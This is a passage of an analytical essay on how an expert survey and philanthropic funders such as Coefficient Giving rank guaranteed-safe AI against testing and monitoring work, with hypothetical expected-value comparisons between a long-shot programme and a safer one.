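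AI may ease the shortage of researchers. ARIA expects most cybersecurity teams to have only two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. Over seven cycles that comes to up to £1.4 million, close to half of a typical £3 million grant. Money spent on computing is less likely than money spent on salaries to take a researcher away from another safety project. But some of the computing money will go to AI companies that are developing machine-checked proof for themselves, so a public programme meant to do work these companies would not do may also become their customer.

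## How experts and grant-makers rank provable safety

On the invented numbers, a funder seeking the most marginal impact could reasonably choose either L or S. Real funders of this kind seem to prefer work like S. Experts rank guaranteed-safe AI below testing and monitoring, and funders appear to do the same. But the experts disagree with one another much more than their average score suggests. The reasons funders have published are mostly about related research, so their preference doesn't show that they have examined guaranteed-safe AI and rejected it.

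### What 53 experts said

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate the areas they knew about, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

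The survey ranking leaves out 29 areas that had too few answers, but guaranteed-safe AI and formal verification had more raters than most of the areas at the top. Guaranteed-safe AI falls under "verifiable and robust AI architectures", and the description respondents saw mentioned it by name.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 | 1 |
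| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities in models | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 | 6 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |
| Control theory for AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 10–11 | 72 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Guaranteed-safe AI still scored 3.92, just below "agree", so on average the raters didn't dismiss it.

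Raters were also sharply split, which the average doesn't show. Verifiable architectures had the highest variance of any area in the survey. With only 12 raters, each answering with a whole number from 1 to 5, we can largely work out how many gave each answer from the published mean and variance. Only one set of answers fits the tractability figures: five people strongly agreed, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. Two sets fit the importance figures. In both, at least seven people strongly agreed, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

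Half of the raters thought that $10 million would bring real progress, and a third thought it would not. An enthusiast would tell a funder that provable safety is one of the best areas in AI safety, while a sceptic would put it near the bottom. By contrast, nearly all of the 16 people who rated the search for hidden abilities gave similar scores.

Each area also had a different group of raters. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who were lead authors on example papers in each area, and asked respondents to choose subjects they knew well. For verifiable architectures, the example papers included Dalrymple's position paper. Many respondents were probably rating their own field. If everyone overrates their own field by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but an area with four raters could easily rank high just because all four work in it.

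### How much the two-year limit matters

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term research that needs more than $10 million. They wanted to help funders with near-term marginal decisions rather than very ambitious bets. ARIA's programme costs more than seven times that $10 million and runs for about four years.

Someone could think L's £60 million is well spent and still doubt that the first £8 million or so would produce anything measurable within two years. The same person might give a high score to a £6 million test of L's technical steps. The question therefore disadvantages programmes whose early work is hard to judge, such as Safeguarded AI, which still had no tool for people to try after about two years.

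However, the time limit seems to explain only part of the low rank. If we rank the areas by importance alone, leaving out tractability, verifiable architectures rise only from 45th to 41st, and formal verification from 54th to 43rd. The importance statement describes a case in which researchers have solved the problems and people are using the solutions, so doubts about deadlines or adoption shouldn't affect this ranking.

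These rankings are very uncertain. The average score for verifiable architectures has a standard error of about half a point, and another half point would move them from 41st to 16th on importance. Even so, the scores don't fit well with the most natural defence of guaranteed-safe AI, which is that experts admire the goal and only doubt the timetable.

Another drawback of the importance scale for long shots is that it has a maximum. A respondent who thinks a method would save a thousand lives and one who thinks it would save humanity can do no more than "strongly agree". Success is worth 10,000 units for L and 300 for S, but both might score 5 for importance. If L scored 1 for tractability and S scored 4, multiplying the two scores would give 5 for L and 20 for S, however large L's prize was. A hits-based funder shouldn't treat such a ranking as a ranking by expected value.

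This ceiling can't explain why three or four raters disagreed that guaranteed-safe AI would matter much even if it worked. They may have thought the guarantees would cover too few of the ways AI could do harm, but that is a guess, because O'Brien and colleagues discuss respondents' comments on only four areas, all near the top of the ranking.

They also list areas that respondents thought important but too difficult to address with $10 million, and suggest that governments are well placed to fund them. The list includes only areas with an average importance rating of at least 4, and verifiable architectures are not on it. Most of the areas listed are in cybersecurity, including access control and secure software development. ARIA now names software verification among Safeguarded AI's possible applications, so its revised plan may be closer than the original to what these experts would want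 from a public agency.

The survey also took place before AI systems became good at writing proofs. Raters would probably rate formal verification as more tractable today, but they would have less reason to change their views on its importance.

### What Coefficient Giving asked for

Respondents risk nothing by giving a research area a high score, so what funders have offered to pay for is a useful comparison. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas and starred eight favourites, including experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and ways to stop a hostile model from sabotaging its developers. Coefficient Giving warned that three other areas would face a high bar.

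None of the 21 areas was formal verification or guaranteed-safe AI. The closest were model architectures that are easier to understand and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent AI, both among the three areas with a high bar. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, mentions formal proofs only in passing, in a suggested project on very small neural networks.

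Coefficient Giving explained that it thought moonshots were promising in the abstract but had "failed to make clear progress". It thought more transparent architectures had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to" their tractability. In both cases, it said it might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". A critic could say all of this about guaranteed-safe AI, but Coefficient Giving didn't, so that would be an inference.

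A proposal based on Dalrymple's plan would probably have struggled as a moonshot application to Coefficient Giving. Applicants had to show that their main problems were tractable and that they could get some real-world feedback, and critics of the plan complained about its lack of prototypes. Coefficient Giving also preferred methods that might compete with today's language models on how much computing power they used, although it was willing to consider methods that needed more. Critics also complained about the cost of verified systems.

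Coefficient Giving shared some of Dalrymple's aims. It pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of well-tested theories rather than trial and error, and it wanted something similar for AI. One of its favourite topics was estimating the probability that a model will do something too rare to find by sampling its answers. That would give a number for the model's risk, as a guaranteed-safe system is meant to do, but it would be an estimate based on the model's inner workings rather than a proved bound.

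It also preferred experiments to mathematics "wherever possible", at least for questions about today's language models. It accepted that some questions need theory because nobody can search through every input. Dalrymple had made much the same argument about the limits of testing, and the two seem to disagree mainly about which theory is likely to help.

The terms of the call would have excluded a programme like L anyway. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and single projects lasted from six months to two years. Safeguarded AI's budget was considerably larger than the entire call's. Applicants also had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them, which would have been awkward for a team modelling a power grid. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered larger grants in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI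 (2026)*. The upper tier started at $1 million and could go above $5 million, but projects still had to finish within one to three years. A team might get money from either funder for one piece of L, but it would probably need someone else to pay for the rest.

Coefficient Giving said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew and wasn't a ranking by importance. Seven of the 21 areas were about making models more transparent. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a traineeship with the funder's technical team, explains that writing part of a call usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. The work is careful, but the result depends on which experts the staff talk to. The survey suggests that if they asked only a few people about guaranteed-safe AI, they could get almost any answer.

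A funder who lacks expertise can have good reason to turn down a whole area. Suppose ten teams each ask for £60 million for a plan like L. One plan has a 4% chance of success, which makes it worth 400 units, and the other nine have no chance. A funder who can recognise the good plan should choose it over S, which is worth 270. A funder who can't tell the plans apart would get an average of 40 units by picking one at random, and so should choose S. The two funders could make opposite decisions even if they agreed completely about the field. ARIA addressed this problem by hiring Dalrymple, but that meant relying on the judgment of an enthusiast.

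Coefficient Giving's later calls covered other subjects. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February 2026, and another, on AI governance, had a deadline that January. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a third call, worth $10–30 million, on how advances in AI could affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. These calls don't show whether the funder has changed its mind about proofs since AI became good at writing them.

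### Ranked lower, unfunded or never proposed

Guaranteed-safe AI was not among Coefficient Giving's 21 priority areas, but the organisation expected to fund some work outside them, with lower priority. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of guaranteed-safe AI, along with ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grant platform Manifund and the Canadian research organisations Mila and CIFAR.

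This proves only that Coefficient Giving contributed some money. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and didn't list amounts, so the contribution could have been $10,000 or $10 million. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review.

The funder co-funded the $20 million American programme on high-confidence machine learning and was one of LawZero's first donors. Both are closely related to guaranteed-safe AI, but neither required the full combination of a world model, a specification and a verifier. LawZero (2025) later announced a Gates Foundation grant for Scientist AI, which it said would also be useful for scientific research and drug discovery. Safe-by-design research can therefore attract philanthropists from outside AI safety, perhaps because even partial progress would be useful to them.

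Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work full-time on guaranteed-safe AI, compared with 10 to 50 on removing dangerous knowledge from models, so the field isn't especially small. But it lists only five outputs for guaranteed-safe AI that year, compared with 18 for the removal of dangerous knowledge. A funder would notice this gap, but it is weak evidence of slow progress because the lists are selective and a long programme's main results may come late.

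Coefficient Giving may also have received few good applications. This is hard to judge because, in its call, the funder told applicants with more than one idea to avoid the areas with a high bar. Many potential applicants were already working for ARIA. Suppose five teams proposed guaranteed-safe AI and the funder accepted one in twenty applications overall. If it treated the five like everyone else, there would still be a 77% chance that it accepted none of them.

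A funder could show how it treated each research area by publishing how many applications it received and accepted in each. Without those figures, it seems fair to conclude that Coefficient Giving gave guaranteed-safe AI a lower priority in 2025 but did not refuse to fund it. It is much less clear whether good proposals lost out as a result.

### What would reverse the ranking

S's lead over L depends on four inputs that funders could reasonably estimate differently. The table changes one input at a time, first using L's original 2% chance of success and then the later figure of 0.8%, which accounts for better proofs but less likely adoption.

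| Single change | L at 2% | L at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | L 200, S 270: choose S | L 80, S 270: choose S |
| L's chance of success doubles | L 400, S 270: choose L | L 160, S 270: choose S |
| L gains a 20% chance of a partial result worth 500 | L 300, S 270: choose L | L 180, S 270: choose S |
| A perfect £6 million test of L comes first | Test 424, S 270: test L | Test 284, S 270: test L |
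| One in three chance that someone else would fund S | L 200, S 180: choose L | L 80, S 180: choose S |

If L's chance of success is 2%, any one of the four changes reverses the ranking, so a funder who prefers S must reject all four or find another reason against L. At 0.8%, only the test reverses the ranking, and only if it wrongly passes no more than about 7% of hopeless cases. How much the other three inputs matter therefore depends largely on the funder's estimate of L's chance of success, which includes a view about when powerful AI will arrive.

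The chance of success is also the only one of the four that funders are known to dispute. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had doubts about tractability and progress, though it was discussing moonshots in general. ARIA backed Safeguarded AI without publishing its own estimate of the probability of success. It may have been more optimistic than Coefficient Giving, or it may have accepted similar odds because it thought success would be worth more.

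Funders seem to agree, at least in principle, on funding moonshots in stages. Coefficient Giving was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months for them, much as ARIA paid for small first phases. But a planning grant would mostly pay for writing a fuller proposal, consulting advisers and finding partners, and only rarely for a small pilot. As with the first phase of ARIA's cancelled competition, funders would learn more about the team than about whether anyone can build the world model. Both fall well short of the £6 million test in the table.

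Both funders also agree that partial success matters. Coefficient Giving looks for projects "where even partial success could be highly valuable", and ARIA promises several kinds in its revised plan. They may well disagree about how much partial success is worth, since their purposes differ, but neither has published a figure.

On additionality, both funders look for neglected work, but they could still reach different answers. Coefficient Giving can count ARIA's £59 million as a reason to spend its own money elsewhere, and an outsider couldn't distinguish that choice from a low opinion of guaranteed-safe AI.

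Forecasts would help distinguish these explanations. If Coefficient Giving and ARIA each published a probability that, say, an unsubsidised power company will be running a verified AI controller by 2030, people could see whether the funders disagree about the odds of success or about its value.
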